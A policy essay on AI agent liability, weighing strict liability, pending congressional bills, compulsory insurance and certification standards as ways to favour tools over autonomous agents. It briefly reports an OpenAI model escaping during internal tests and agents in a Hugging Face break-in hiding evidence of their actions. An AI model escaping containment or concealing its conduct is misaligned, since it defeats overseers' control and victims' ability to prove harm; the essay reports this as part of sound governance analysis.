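The Future of Life Institute's bill covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train and are powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm. This definition does not mention autonomy, so a chatbot that helps somebody make a biological weapon would fall under the same rule as an agent that makes one by itself. The bill excludes narrow, single-task tools, which encourages developers to build specialised systems, but it gives them no special credit for keeping a person in charge of a general one.

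Aguirre would treat systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence as abnormally dangerous, but would return developers to fault-based liability if their systems qualified for a "safe harbour". The exemptions cover weak, narrow, passive or controllable systems, and models trained with relatively little computing power. A capable and general system could therefore qualify if it was passive.

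The most important category here is "passive", which Aguirre defines strictly. The system must have very little ability to act or carry out complex multi-step tasks without direct human involvement, "even under modest modification". A frontier model sold only in a chat window would probably fail this test, because a programmer can easily turn it into an agent. The test addresses the real danger, but under it a developer gains little by removing autonomy from a product if the model could easily be made autonomous elsewhere. To benefit, the company would have to train models that are bad at acting alone, or prove that its controls work.

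Aguirre also wants executives and board members to be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Prison deters people however little money their company has, so this helps with the judgment-proof problem. But because personal liability would require serious fault, it would not penalise a careful company for choosing autonomy. Every safe harbour except the one based on computing power would also require a government agency, or an auditor credentialed by one, to approve the developer's case.

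A milder approach leaves the question to courts. In a companion bill on product liability, the Future of Life Institute (2026) lists mechanisms for human control among the factors that courts should consider when deciding whether a model is defective. A judge could then hold the lack of an approval step against a developer without deciding what an agent is. But developers would not know in advance how much human control was enough.

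### Four bills in Congress

Josh Hawley, who proposed licensing with Blumenthal in 2023, has since co-sponsored two liability bills. In 2025 he and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in the U.S. Senate. In October 2026 he and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make operators and developers of agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The same month, Lori Trahan released a draft of her CLAIM Act in the House. The SAFE AI Act, also a draft, has one Republican backer and covers much more than liability. Congress has passed none of them.

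| Bill | Who could pay | For what | Does it single out autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers who modify or misuse a system | Careless design or warnings, broken promises about the product, and defects even if the developer took every possible care | No |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of agents | Hacking, if they were at fault | Yes |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm to third parties, even with reasonable care | Yes, if it covers only agents |
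| SAFE AI Act | Developers | A model's unintended actions against third parties | Indirectly |

The AI LEAD Act opens with a finding that AI shifts decisions away from people, "often without direct human oversight". But its liability rules cover any software that makes or assists predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions, so they apply to a spam filter as much as to an unattended agent. Its strict liability rule requires a defect at the time of sale or distribution, so it might not apply to a model that escapes during its developer's own tests, as an OpenAI model did.

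Even so, plaintiffs could use the bill to argue that an agent's autonomy made its design careless. They would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, and a version of the agent that asks before taking risky actions is an obvious one. The bill counts unexpected skills and behaviours as part of the design, which would make it harder for a developer to deny responsibility for what its agent did. It would also fill some gaps in current law by letting victims recover for purely financial harm and preventing developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably.

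The bill would put hardly any pressure on users, whom it also calls deployers. It says that using a product as its developer intended is neither misuse nor a modification. A business that switched on an unattended mode the developer had advertised would therefore usually owe nothing, which is the reverse of what Buterin wants. If the developer is insolvent or the court cannot reach it, however, the deployer could be liable in its place, which gives deployers a good reason to avoid buying agents from companies with no money. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, the bill would also apply to harm from before it became law, as long as the victim sued afterwards. That would be a heavy penalty for past designs, but it cannot influence choices companies have already made.

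The AI Agent Accountability Act treats autonomy in the opposite way, covering only agents but requiring fault. According to the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, it would amend the main federal hacking law to make an operator liable for knowingly letting an agent recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims, and Murphy says executives could go to prison. This would close much of the gap the intent requirement leaves for unattended agents.

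On Shavell's reasoning, a fault-based bill should make companies build agents more carefully but not make them build fewer. In practice, it might also lead them to build slightly fewer. Nobody knows yet which precautions a court would call reasonable for an agent that can hack, so even a careful developer would face some risk of prosecution, which a company could avoid under this bill by selling only tools. This extra reason to prefer tools would fade as courts decided cases and reduced the uncertainty.

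Trahan's draft bill comes closest to what a tool-only norm needs. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes it as clarifying developers' liability when their agents cause harm, and it would apply even to a developer that took reasonable care. On that reading, it would not make developers of tools liable. However, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the beneficiaries more broadly as people harmed by emerging AI systems. If the bill covered all such systems, it would discourage agents only to the extent that they caused more harm than tools did.

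The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This could be a useful way to target autonomy without defining it. Few actions are unintended when a person reads and approves each step, but an agent that works all night can take many. The rule would not help a victim if the user had approved a harmful action without reading it, because the developer could argue that somebody had intended it. The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, so Buterin would probably not welcome it as an alternative to central control.

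### Could victims win in time?

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but a victim still has to prove who caused the harm. The Future of Life Institute complains that only a few companies hold the necessary evidence about design, training and safety. It proposes removing the need to prove a defect, which would shorten the case but not show whose model was responsible. Agents can make responsibility especially hard to prove. 葉 reports that the Hugging Face break-in involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which tried to hide evidence of what they had done. Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor, told senators that no law requires AI companies to report when somebody hacks or exploits their frontier models.

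In other respects, causation is easier to prove for an agent than for a chatbot. If a chatbot gives someone bad advice, the developer can argue that the person would have done the same thing anyway. An agent that deletes a database does the harm itself and usually leaves logs. The AI LEAD Act would let a court infer a defect from circumstantial evidence if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. Aguirre wants joint and several liability partly because a victim could then sue any responsible company without first working out how much each contributed.

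Strict liability may also produce more evidence about the dangers of AI models. A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* points out that under negligence, a company that tests its model and finds a danger has created evidence against itself, so it may prefer not to test. If the company has to pay regardless of fault, it gains by finding the danger first. This argument doesn't extend to records of what an agent did. A victim would need those records to prove causation, so a strictly liable company still has a reason to keep as few of them as it can. The rule would therefore work better with a legal duty to keep logs.

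Lawsuits are also slow. Aguirre expects them to take years and then produce fines too small to matter to the largest companies, which is one reason he wants personal liability for executives. Delay alone weakens the incentive but would have to be long to remove it. Suppose the firm in the example expects to pay all damages in full, but five years late, and can earn 10 per cent a year on the money until then. The tool's advantage falls from $7.8m to about $3.3m, and the delay would have to exceed eleven years before the agent became the more profitable choice. Courts often add interest, which would reduce the effect of delay.

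Liability may do little to deter a company that expects superintelligence within three years. It might expect to be either dominant or bankrupt before a verdict arrives, and damages would not worry it much in either case. Aguirre would let judges halt clearly dangerous training or operation before harm occurs. That would be much faster, but it would give judges a power very similar to a regulator's.

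### Would liability discourage the wrong products?

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) responds to the lawyer Kevin Frazier, who supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation. Frazier argued that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and hurt smaller developers, and that it was too early to rely on tort law while norms for AI were still forming. Weil thinks the moratorium would have replaced emerging accountability with a regulatory vacuum.

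Shavell's model suggests that strict liability should stop only activities that do more harm than good, since people engaged in other activities can pay the damages and still profit. But AI developers do not collect all the benefits of their products. If an agent helped a laboratory find a cure for malaria, most of the gain would go to patients, while the developer would still have to pay for the agent's accidents. Strict liability could then discourage developers from building an agent whose benefits exceed its harms. Republican senators have a related worry about competition with China. Roll Call reported that Joni Ernst told a Senate hearing in September that the United States must not fall behind.

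Supporters of a tool-only norm want liability to discourage agents but not tools. Stricter liability should have little effect on tools if courts measure harm accurately. In the example, the tool loses only $0.2m of its $6m value even when the firm pays for all the harm. Legal fees and unpredictable verdicts might still hurt small tool developers, because these costs are not proportional to the harm a product causes. A rule limited to agents would protect these developers better than a general one.

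Buterin's main worry about developer liability is that it would lead to more closed source, identity checks and surveillance. A developer that pays for its customers' accidents has a reason to find out who they are and what they are doing. Buterin also fears that companies would cut off whole regions or quietly cooperate with governments to restrict particular people. The Future of Life Institute's bill would add to this pressure by making a developer that published a model's weights strictly liable for five years for any foreseeable catastrophe that somebody caused with them.

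Placing liability on users avoids much of this, but users are the least able to pay. A developer could offer better contract terms to customers who keep approval steps switched on. It would then only have to record whether somebody approved each consequential action, not read the customer's documents. But the record would not prove that anyone read what they approved, and to be sure of that, the developer would have to watch its customers much more closely.

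## Could mandatory insurance restrain AI agents?

Mandatory insurance requires a firm to hold a minimum amount of liability cover and pay a yearly premium, even if no harm ever occurs. This is the usual answer to the judgment-proof problem, in which a firm could not pay for a catastrophe it caused. Such a firm can still pay a premium, and victims can collect from the insurer when the firm has nothing left. Because the insurer's own money is at stake, it also has a reason to ask how much the firm delegates to its AI agents.

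### How an insurer acts as a regulator

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, describe what insuring agents would involve. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells cover for agents, and the co-authors include people from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI. If a company wanted an agent to buy its supplies unattended, the process would go roughly like this:

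1. The insurer assesses the risk. It asks whether the agent recommends purchases or makes them, how closely a person oversees it, and how often that person overrules it. Specialists also test the agent, both in normal conditions and under attack.
2. It sets a price. It multiplies the cost of a typical accident by the chance of one per task and by the number of tasks. It then adjusts the result for the agent's design, the industry and the risk that one fault hits many customers at once, and adds a profit margin.
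3. It attaches conditions. The policy might require logs, a person's approval for large orders, or the "rule of two". Under that rule an agent may do at most two of three risky things: read untrusted material, see private data, and communicate with outsiders or make important changes.
4. It monitors the agent during the year. It can repeat the tests every few months, and the company that supplies the model could report which tools the agent uses and whether the approval steps really operate.
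5. It pays claims after checking the logs. If the company had switched off approvals that it promised to keep, the insurer may refuse to pay.
6. It decides whether to renew the policy, and on what terms.

Suppose the agent makes 100,000 purchases a year, one in 10,000 goes wrong, and the average mistake costs $20,000. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, and if the insurer's margin is 10 per cent of the premium, the premium is about $222,000. If having a person approve large orders would halve the losses, it would also cut the premium by about $111,000, and the company would add that step as long as the delay cost it less than that. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers already vary their premiums by up to about 40 per cent after safety inspections, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25 per cent for good security.

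Insurance also weakens a company's incentive to be careful, since the insurer pays for accidents. Economists call this moral hazard, and insurers limit it by leaving part of each loss with the insured company. Refusing claims is a cruder remedy, because it may leave the victim unpaid. A compulsory scheme would probably have to make the insurer pay the victim first and then recover the money from the company.

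### Weil's proposal

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026), published eight days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, proposes that the law require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. It responds to plans for government-approved private auditors, known as independent verification organisations (IVOs), which developers would usually choose and pay. Weil expects these auditors to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis, whereas a lenient insurer would lose its own money.

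The government would set the minimum cover for different circumstances and check that insurers were solvent and followed ordinary rules of conduct. Insurers, not the government, would judge which models are safe, using their own specialists or an outside firm, and would write their safety rules into the policy. Developers would get no immunity in return for carrying insurance. Weil would count it as a success if a developer had to slow down or change direction because it could not afford the premium for what it was doing.

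Premiums would depend on what an insurer can observe before anything goes wrong, such as the computing power used in training, safety test results and how widely the developer deploys the model. Insurers would charge more where the risk was unclear, which would act as "a tax on opacity and misalignment". Weil answers the objection that nobody has the data to price such risks by saying that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses.

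Each policy would last a year and cover the developer's operations as a whole. Ordinary updates to a model would need no new policy, but a major change would make the insurer assess and price the risk again, which insurers call re-underwriting. The essay gives three examples of such a change:

- a new frontier training run
- the release of a model's weights when customers could previously reach it only through the developer
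- capabilities beyond those that the insurer had evaluated

None of these is an increase in autonomy, so a developer that added an unattended mode to an existing model might keep its insurance policy unchanged until the next renewal. A legislature that wanted a tool-only norm could easily add increases in autonomy to the list.

Weil admits that premiums will not reflect tail risk. An insurer that could not pay for an engineered pandemic is judgment-proof too, so it has no more reason than a paid auditor to worry about one. The proposal therefore adds other measures for extreme risks. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones, and public officials would monitor the most extreme risks. If one frontier developer caused a catastrophe, all of them might share the cost, and the government might pay part of the remainder. Courts could still award punitive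 damages for near misses.

The essay also argues that precautions against ordinary accidents help prevent catastrophes. Stronger containment and closer monitoring would have helped against the Hugging Face break-in, and they would help against a much worse escape. This argument is persuasive for containment but less so for the choice between an agent and a tool. An insurer might agree to insure an agent with enough monitoring to make ordinary accidents rare, and charge almost nothing for the remaining risk of catastrophe.

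### How much cover would favour the tool?

The invented firm from earlier shows how much cover the law would have to require. If the firm is strictly liable and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss, cover for ordinary accidents costs it $2m a year with the agent and $0.1m with the tool. This cuts the agent's advantage over the tool from $4m to $2.1m.

The yearly chance of a $100bn catastrophe is 0.01 per cent with the agent and 0.0001 per cent with the tool. If victims can collect up to a limit L, covering the catastrophe costs 0.0001 × L for the agent and 0.000001 × L for the tool. The two systems are equally profitable when the difference uses up the agent's lead:

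0.0001L − 0.000001L = $2.1m

L = $2.1m ÷ 0.000099 ≈ $21.2bn

The firm switches from the agent to the tool once its cover exceeds this amount. The amount matches the roughly $21bn the firm would need of its own money, because it makes no difference to victims whether the insurer or the firm pays them.

Nobody sells anything close to $21.2bn of cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the highest limits on specialist AI policies at $25m to $50m per customer. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300m of cover for new AI risks in 2025. For the firm in the example, $300m of catastrophe cover would add only $30,000 a year to the agent's cost.

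The whole market is larger. Trout and colleagues think companies could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate, and that private insurers could survive a catastrophe in the low tens of billions. So insurers might be able to bear a $21.2bn loss once. But they would have to promise that much to every firm with a dangerous agent, and all the world's cyber policies bring in only about $16bn a year in premiums.

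The break-even figure also depends heavily on the odds of catastrophe. If both catastrophes were ten times as likely, $2.1bn of cover would be enough, and insurers might be able to offer that within a few years. If they were a tenth as likely, the firm would need $212bn of cover. That is more than the catastrophe would cost, so no amount of insurance would make the tool the better choice for the firm.

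Real premiums also exceed the expected loss, especially for rare disasters, because insurers must hold capital in reserve. If every premium in the example were one and a half times the expected loss, the break-even limit would fall to about $7.7bn, and at twice the expected loss it would fall to about $1bn. The firm would then choose the tool partly because insurance was expensive, rather than because the agent's harm outweighed its benefits.

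Competition could have the opposite effect, because an insurer with $5bn of capital can lose only $5bn, even if it has promised to pay $21.2bn. It could charge the firm $0.5m a year for catastrophe cover instead of $2.1m and win the business from a more prudent rival. A high minimum would therefore work only if the government also made insurers hold enough capital, or buy enough cover from other insurers, to pay what they have promised.

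A lower minimum could still matter to firms with little money. A start-up with $10m to lose expects to pay $0.2m a year for the agent's ordinary accidents, since it would go bankrupt before paying the rest. If it had to insure against the full $100m in damages, it would pay $2m a year, and some start-ups would find the agent no longer worth it. For a firm with $1bn, compulsory cover of $100m would add nothing to the damages victims could collect, although the insurer's inspections might still help.

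The economist Judson Boomhower found in 2019 that about 6 per cent of oil and gas producers in Texas left the business immediately when the state made them insure against environmental damage. Most of those that left were small, and they tended to have worse environmental records. Pollution also fell. This is good evidence that compulsory insurance can reduce a risky activity as well as make it safer, though the damage in this case was small enough to insure.

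### Exclusions and specialist policies

American insurers have been withdrawing cover for AI risks. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, issued forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) explains that the exclusions apply to bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Some insurers have gone further. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose cover for a claim merely because the plaintiff alleged that AI was used.

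State regulators approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, with Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approving the most. Insurers may not use the exclusions, even once approved. AIG, for example, obtained permission but said it had no current plans to act on it.

These exclusions do little to support a tool-only norm because they apply to agents and tools alike. The standard wording covers any system that learns from data and can create content, so a company would lose cover for a translation program as well as for an unattended agent. In July 2026 the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting separate exclusions for agentic AI. Those could give companies a reason to prefer tools, as long as they didn't define every chatbot that can search the web as an agent.

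Most existing policies do not mention AI. Trout and colleagues report that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to agents comes from this "silent" cover, which insurers never priced. Rosanes notes that some people in the industry think AIUC's warnings are overstated and point out that it profits from demand for specialist policies. But if Trout and colleagues' estimate is roughly right, most insured companies pay the same premium whether they use an agent or a tool.

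Specialist insurers do look at the AI itself. Munich Re and the customer agree on an accuracy target for a model, and Munich Re pays if the model falls short. Armilla covers false or inaccurate output, and AIUC insures agents that have passed its own tests. PYMNTS reports coverage limits from $2m to $50m, and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year.

Even these policies may not cover the worst risks. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that originate in the underlying model, because three developers supply more than 80 per cent of the business market and one defect could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. The exclusion protects insurers from ruin, but it also means that premiums reflect only how a business uses the model and leave out the danger of the model itself.

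The retreat may be temporary. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will probably grow, as one did for cyber risks. If they are right, any restraint the exclusions now impose will weaken as more cover becomes available.

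### When does refusal stop anyone?

CSIS argues that, for most American businesses, an activity they cannot insure is in effect prohibited. Its main example is from 2012, when Western governments cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Iran's oil exports fell sharply because nearly all major oil ports refuse to admit uninsured ships. Similarly, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, and large construction projects halted because their bank loans required that cover.

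In both cases, somebody else required the insurance. Nobody yet requires it of frontier AI developers, and they operate without it. OpenAI faces claims far larger than its reported $300m of cover. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn from its own funds to settle a copyright case. A large company can also meet an insurance requirement on paper by setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent, without bringing in outside money or judgment.

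AI agents kept spreading in the first half of 2026, while the exclusions took effect. This is only weak evidence that exclusions don't restrain anyone, because many of the businesses using them still had policies that covered AI without mentioning it. The next few rounds of policy renewals will be a better test.

Customers could demand insurance even if no law required it. Businesses routinely refuse suppliers that cannot show proof of insurance, and a hospital might reject an unattended billing agent for the same reason. But the hospital would mainly want cover for its own losses, and would have much less reason to care whether the agent's maker could compensate a stranger whose computers the agent had broken into. Consumers rarely ask about insurance.

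An insurer's refusal to provide cover would bind everyone only if the law required insurance, and that requirement would give private insurers a power close to that of a licensing authority. The law would have to prevent developers from meeting the requirement through captive insurers, which they own themselves. It would also have to cover systems that a developer runs internally, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested.

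### Has insurance made other industries safer?

Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers make good regulators. In 2012 Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers, to protect their own money, do much of a regulator's work by setting standards, monitoring conduct and verifying harm. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 with cases in which insurers charged too little in order to win customers, failed to cooperate on safety, or helped customers comply superficially and hide information.

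*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) develops a theory from these examples. Insurance always creates some moral hazard, so it can reduce harm overall only where firms were already taking too little care and the insurer can correct this. Trout sees the most room for improvement in rare, very large accidents that hurt strangers, because customers do not punish a firm for those. Harm from a rogue agent fits that description well. But Trout does not expect the ordinary market to produce the right kind of insurer. The law would have to require cover specifically for catastrophes, forbid captive insurers and encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned jointly by the developers. Trout did the research before joining AIUC, which did not fund it.

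#### Motor insurance

Massachusetts made motor insurance compulsory in 1927, and every other American state except New Hampshire eventually followed. Insurers also fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959, whose crash ratings have led manufacturers to redesign their cars. Trout and colleagues report that the risk of death or serious injury in a rollover was 27 per cent lower in cars from 2010 to 2016 than in those from the late 1990s, and credit the ratings with much of the improvement.

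The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, however, studied American states from 1970 to 1998, when many of them made car insurance compulsory, and found in 2004 that wider coverage led to more traffic deaths. This was probably due to moral hazard, with insured drivers being a little less careful. Insurers' research can still make cars safer, so the two findings are compatible. Neither is evidence that insurance reduced driving. Americans drove far more miles in 2023 than in 1994, with fewer deaths per mile. If agents followed the same course, there would be more of them and each would be safer, which is not what supporters of a tool-only norm want.

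#### Cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, a cybersecurity scholar, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that lead firms to reduce AI's risks. They treat cyber insurance as the best guide to AI insurance. According to CSIS's summary of their study, cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security, and checked their customers superficially. The insurers also reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably financed further attacks.

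Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, concedes part of this. Some cyber insurers even supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. But insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously and generally require basic protections such as a second login step. The paper also cites a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by about 70 per cent over four years among insured firms and by 250 per cent across the economy. The insured firms may have been more careful to begin with, so the survey does not establish that insurance protected them.

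Trout has a better reply, that crude prices can still be useful. Even an insurer that can't tell careful developers from careless ones will discourage excessive use of AI if it charges more to companies that use more of it. Shavell found that strict liability has this effect on activity and negligence does not. To support a tool-only norm, however, premiums must fall mostly on agents, as they would if they were based on the number of consequential actions a system takes without approval. Premiums based on revenue or total use would burden a translation service as much as a fleet of agents.

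#### Nuclear insurance

Nuclear power is the strongest case for insurers. By the 1970s, with very little data, they estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Trout reports that this was right to within a factor of ten, whereas a government report of the time estimated one in 20,000. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up an institute whose members inspect one another's plants, and a mutual insurer gives discounts for good results. Serious incidents have since fallen by more than a factor of ten.

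Insurers probably deserve some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much, because a federal regulator also licenses and inspects every American reactor. Trout describes the insurers' work as a supplement to public efforts. Nuclear insurance is therefore poor evidence that insurers could keep reactors safe alone.

### The layers of the Price-Anderson Act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for compulsory insurance for AI companies on the nuclear model. That model comes from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which divides the cost of a reactor accident into layers:

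1. The owner buys about $500m of private insurance for each site.
2. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, whoever caused the accident. Trout and colleagues put this layer at roughly $13bn. Since an adjustment for inflation in 2023, each reactor can owe about $158m, so some 95 reactors could raise about $15bn.
3. Above that, the owners' liability ends. Congress has promised to consider further compensation for victims, but the Act sets aside no fixed sum for it.

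CSIS describes a version for AI with about $500m of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. The total would be close to the $21.2bn at which the firm in the example switches to the tool. But the pool would put less pressure on the firm to switch, because if five developers shared it equally, the one whose agent caused the catastrophe would pay only a fifth. Weil likes this arrangement because it gives each developer a stake in how careful its rivals are. The rivals would have a reason to demand better containment, but they would be less likely to demand that anyone give up agents, since they sell agents too.

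AI is also harder to fit into such a scheme than nuclear power. There are few reactors, their locations are known, and one regulator oversees them. As CSIS points out, businesses have built the same few AI models into many processes, so one defect could cause thousands of separate losses. A layered scheme would work better for the few frontier developers than for everyone who runs an agent.

More fundamentally, Congress passed the Act to get reactors built. Electric companies had refused to invest in nuclear power without a limit on their losses, and Trout and colleagues praise the scheme for nurturing the industry. A similar cap could reassure investors in autonomous agents. In the example, capping the firm's liability at $15bn would leave the agent more profitable than the tool, even if the firm paid the full expected cost of harm below the cap.

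### Would insurers charge for autonomy itself?

Trout and colleagues want underwriters to ask how autonomous a system is. An insurer that followed this advice would charge more for an agent than for a tool, but it would also earn more from the agent. In the example, an insurer that keeps 10 per cent of each premium earns about $220,000 a year from covering the agent's ordinary accidents and $11,000 from covering the tool's. The insurer benefits if the agent has fewer accidents than the premium assumes, but not if the customer gives up the agent.

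Insurers will therefore probably encourage monitoring more than abstention. Suppose the firm in the example spends $0.2m a year on monitoring, and this halves the agent's chance of both kinds of accident. Because the agent is now safer, the firm has more reason to keep it, and the cover needed to make the tool the better choice rises from $21.2bn to about $59bn.

The people who sell this insurance are openly enthusiastic about agents. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist called the insurance "the path forward for faster, more secure AI adoption" (Insurance Journal, 2025). In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) observe that routine human review limits the gains from automation. They propose pricing and insuring the risk of individual tasks so that firms can accept an autonomous system's occasional failures. Under this proposal, a firm would buy insurance partly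 so that it could stop routinely reviewing its agents' work.

Insurers are more likely to insist on human approval where it costs little and prevents expensive accidents. Requiring a person to sign off on the few irreversible actions would meet both conditions. An insurer could also ask how often reviewers overrule the agent, to catch customers who approve everything without reading it. Mandatory cover on these terms would support something like the Hugging Face researchers' norm, which accepts semi-autonomous agents. It would do much less to support Buterin's norm, because an insurer has no reason to object to an agent that works all night if it gets human approval before deleting anything.

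## Can standards and private certification restrain agents?

An insurer that wants a person to approve an agent's irreversible actions must define those actions and specify how to verify the approval. Once it writes these requirements down for others to follow, it has a standard. Certification adds an outside body that tests whether a product or company meets the standard. Both are voluntary at first, and they appeal to people who distrust a central regulator because private experts can write the rules and revise them as the technology changes. They support a tool-only norm only if the standards limit autonomy, and so far the people who write standards for agents have mostly wanted to help companies sell agents.

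### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Fire insurers had a similar problem with electricity in the 1890s. Bad wiring was burning down buildings they had insured, and they needed honest assessments of a technology they did not understand. In 1894 they backed a new testing laboratory, the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which grew into Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Weil argues that UL earned its authority in the decades when it answered to insurers, because they paid the claims when it made mistakes. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, and UL's mark appears on billions of products.

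No federal law requires a household toaster to carry a safety mark, but a manufacturer would struggle to sell one without it. Many retailers require certification, and local inspectors look for the mark when they check electrical equipment. The federal workplace-safety agency forbids employers to use many kinds of electrical equipment unless a laboratory it recognises has certified them.

A standard for agents could become binding in much the same way. Business customers could write it into their contracts, as they have with SOC 2, an audit of how a software company protects its customers' data. No law requires a SOC 2 report, yet start-ups pay for one because large customers ask to see it before signing. Insurers could charge more to cover an agent that fails the standard, or refuse to cover it.

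Courts can also give force to a standard, because they treat industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, though not as proof. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owner of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though tugs did not yet generally carry them. A court could likewise decide that every seller of unattended agents was too lax. But such rulings are unusual, and a company with a certificate would normally be in a stronger position than one without.

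Governments are large customers too, and the law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects federal standards for agents to influence procurement requirements and supervisory actions. Cybersecurity offers a precedent. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cannot regulate companies, but since the end of 2017 the Pentagon's contracts have obliged suppliers that handle certain sensitive information to follow NIST's security requirements.

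### What do agent standards require?

AIUC, the company that sells insurance for AI agents, also produces a standard for them called AIUC-1. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026) reports that the requirements fall into six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Schellman, a large SOC 2 auditor, was the first firm accredited to check companies against it, and the voice-AI company ElevenLabs was the first to get a certificate.

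Much of the standard concerns testing and monitoring. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, auditors check whether a company tests its agent against attacks, invented facts and "unauthorized tool calls" (uses of other software that the agent has no permission for). They also look for named people responsible for the agent and a plan for when it fails. According to an excerpt published by LatticeFlow AI, which sells testing software, a company must define the types of risky output, including risky tool calls, based on how it uses the system, and test for them before deploying an important change.

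These requirements keep an agent within its permissions but do not limit how much permission a company can give it. If a company lets its agent pay every invoice under $50,000 overnight, the agent stays within its permissions by paying them. Of the requirements listed in CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the closest to an approval step is an alerting system that flags high-risk outputs for human review. A person could review a payment before it goes out, or only read about it the next morning. AIUC-1 does not appear to name any action that a person must always approve, so an agent at L5, where the user can only watch or press the off-switch, could probably earn a certificate.

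The people behind AIUC-1 had little reason to make it stricter. AIUC-1's *The standard for AI agent security, safety and reliability*, a guide for Latin American companies, credits more than 100 security chiefs from Fortune 500 companies and lists technical contributors from Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Salesforce, all of which sell agents or the models inside them. arc42's *AIUC-1* warns that one small company drives the initiative for profit. AIUC does have an advantage over most certifiers, because insurers lose money if an agent it has passed causes an insured loss. The early UL was similar in that respect, but it did not try to reduce the number of electrical appliances.

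The federal government's work on agents has a similar purpose. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched an initiative on agent standards in early 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says the aim is to ensure that agents "capable of autonomous actions" are "widely adopted with confidence", work securely for their users and connect smoothly with other systems. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents communicate, and research on agents' security and identity. CAISI also held listening sessions on barriers to adoption. Better security and reliable identification would make accidents rarer and make it easier to find out whose agent caused one, but they wouldn't discourage anyone from running an agent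 unattended.

Some frameworks contain limits on autonomy. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* (2026) matches safeguards for agents to a catalogue of controls that includes human approval for sensitive actions, double sign-off for high-risk categories, lists of permitted tools, and caps on how fast and how widely an agent can act. These controls would accommodate an L2 assistant or a careful L4 agent, but not an L5 agent. However, organisations select the controls that suit each deployment, so a company could choose logging and an off-switch and leave out approval.

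### Do standards make agents respectable?

Supporters of a tool-only norm could reasonably fear that standards will legitimise the systems they want companies to give up. A purchasing manager who hesitates to let a program spend money overnight may stop worrying once it has a certificate. If the program then wipes a stranger's records, its owner can cite the certificate in court as evidence of care, so a standard that permits unattended agents can protect the decision to use one under negligence law. UL's history supports this objection, since testing made electricity safe enough to insure and helped it spread into nearly every American home.

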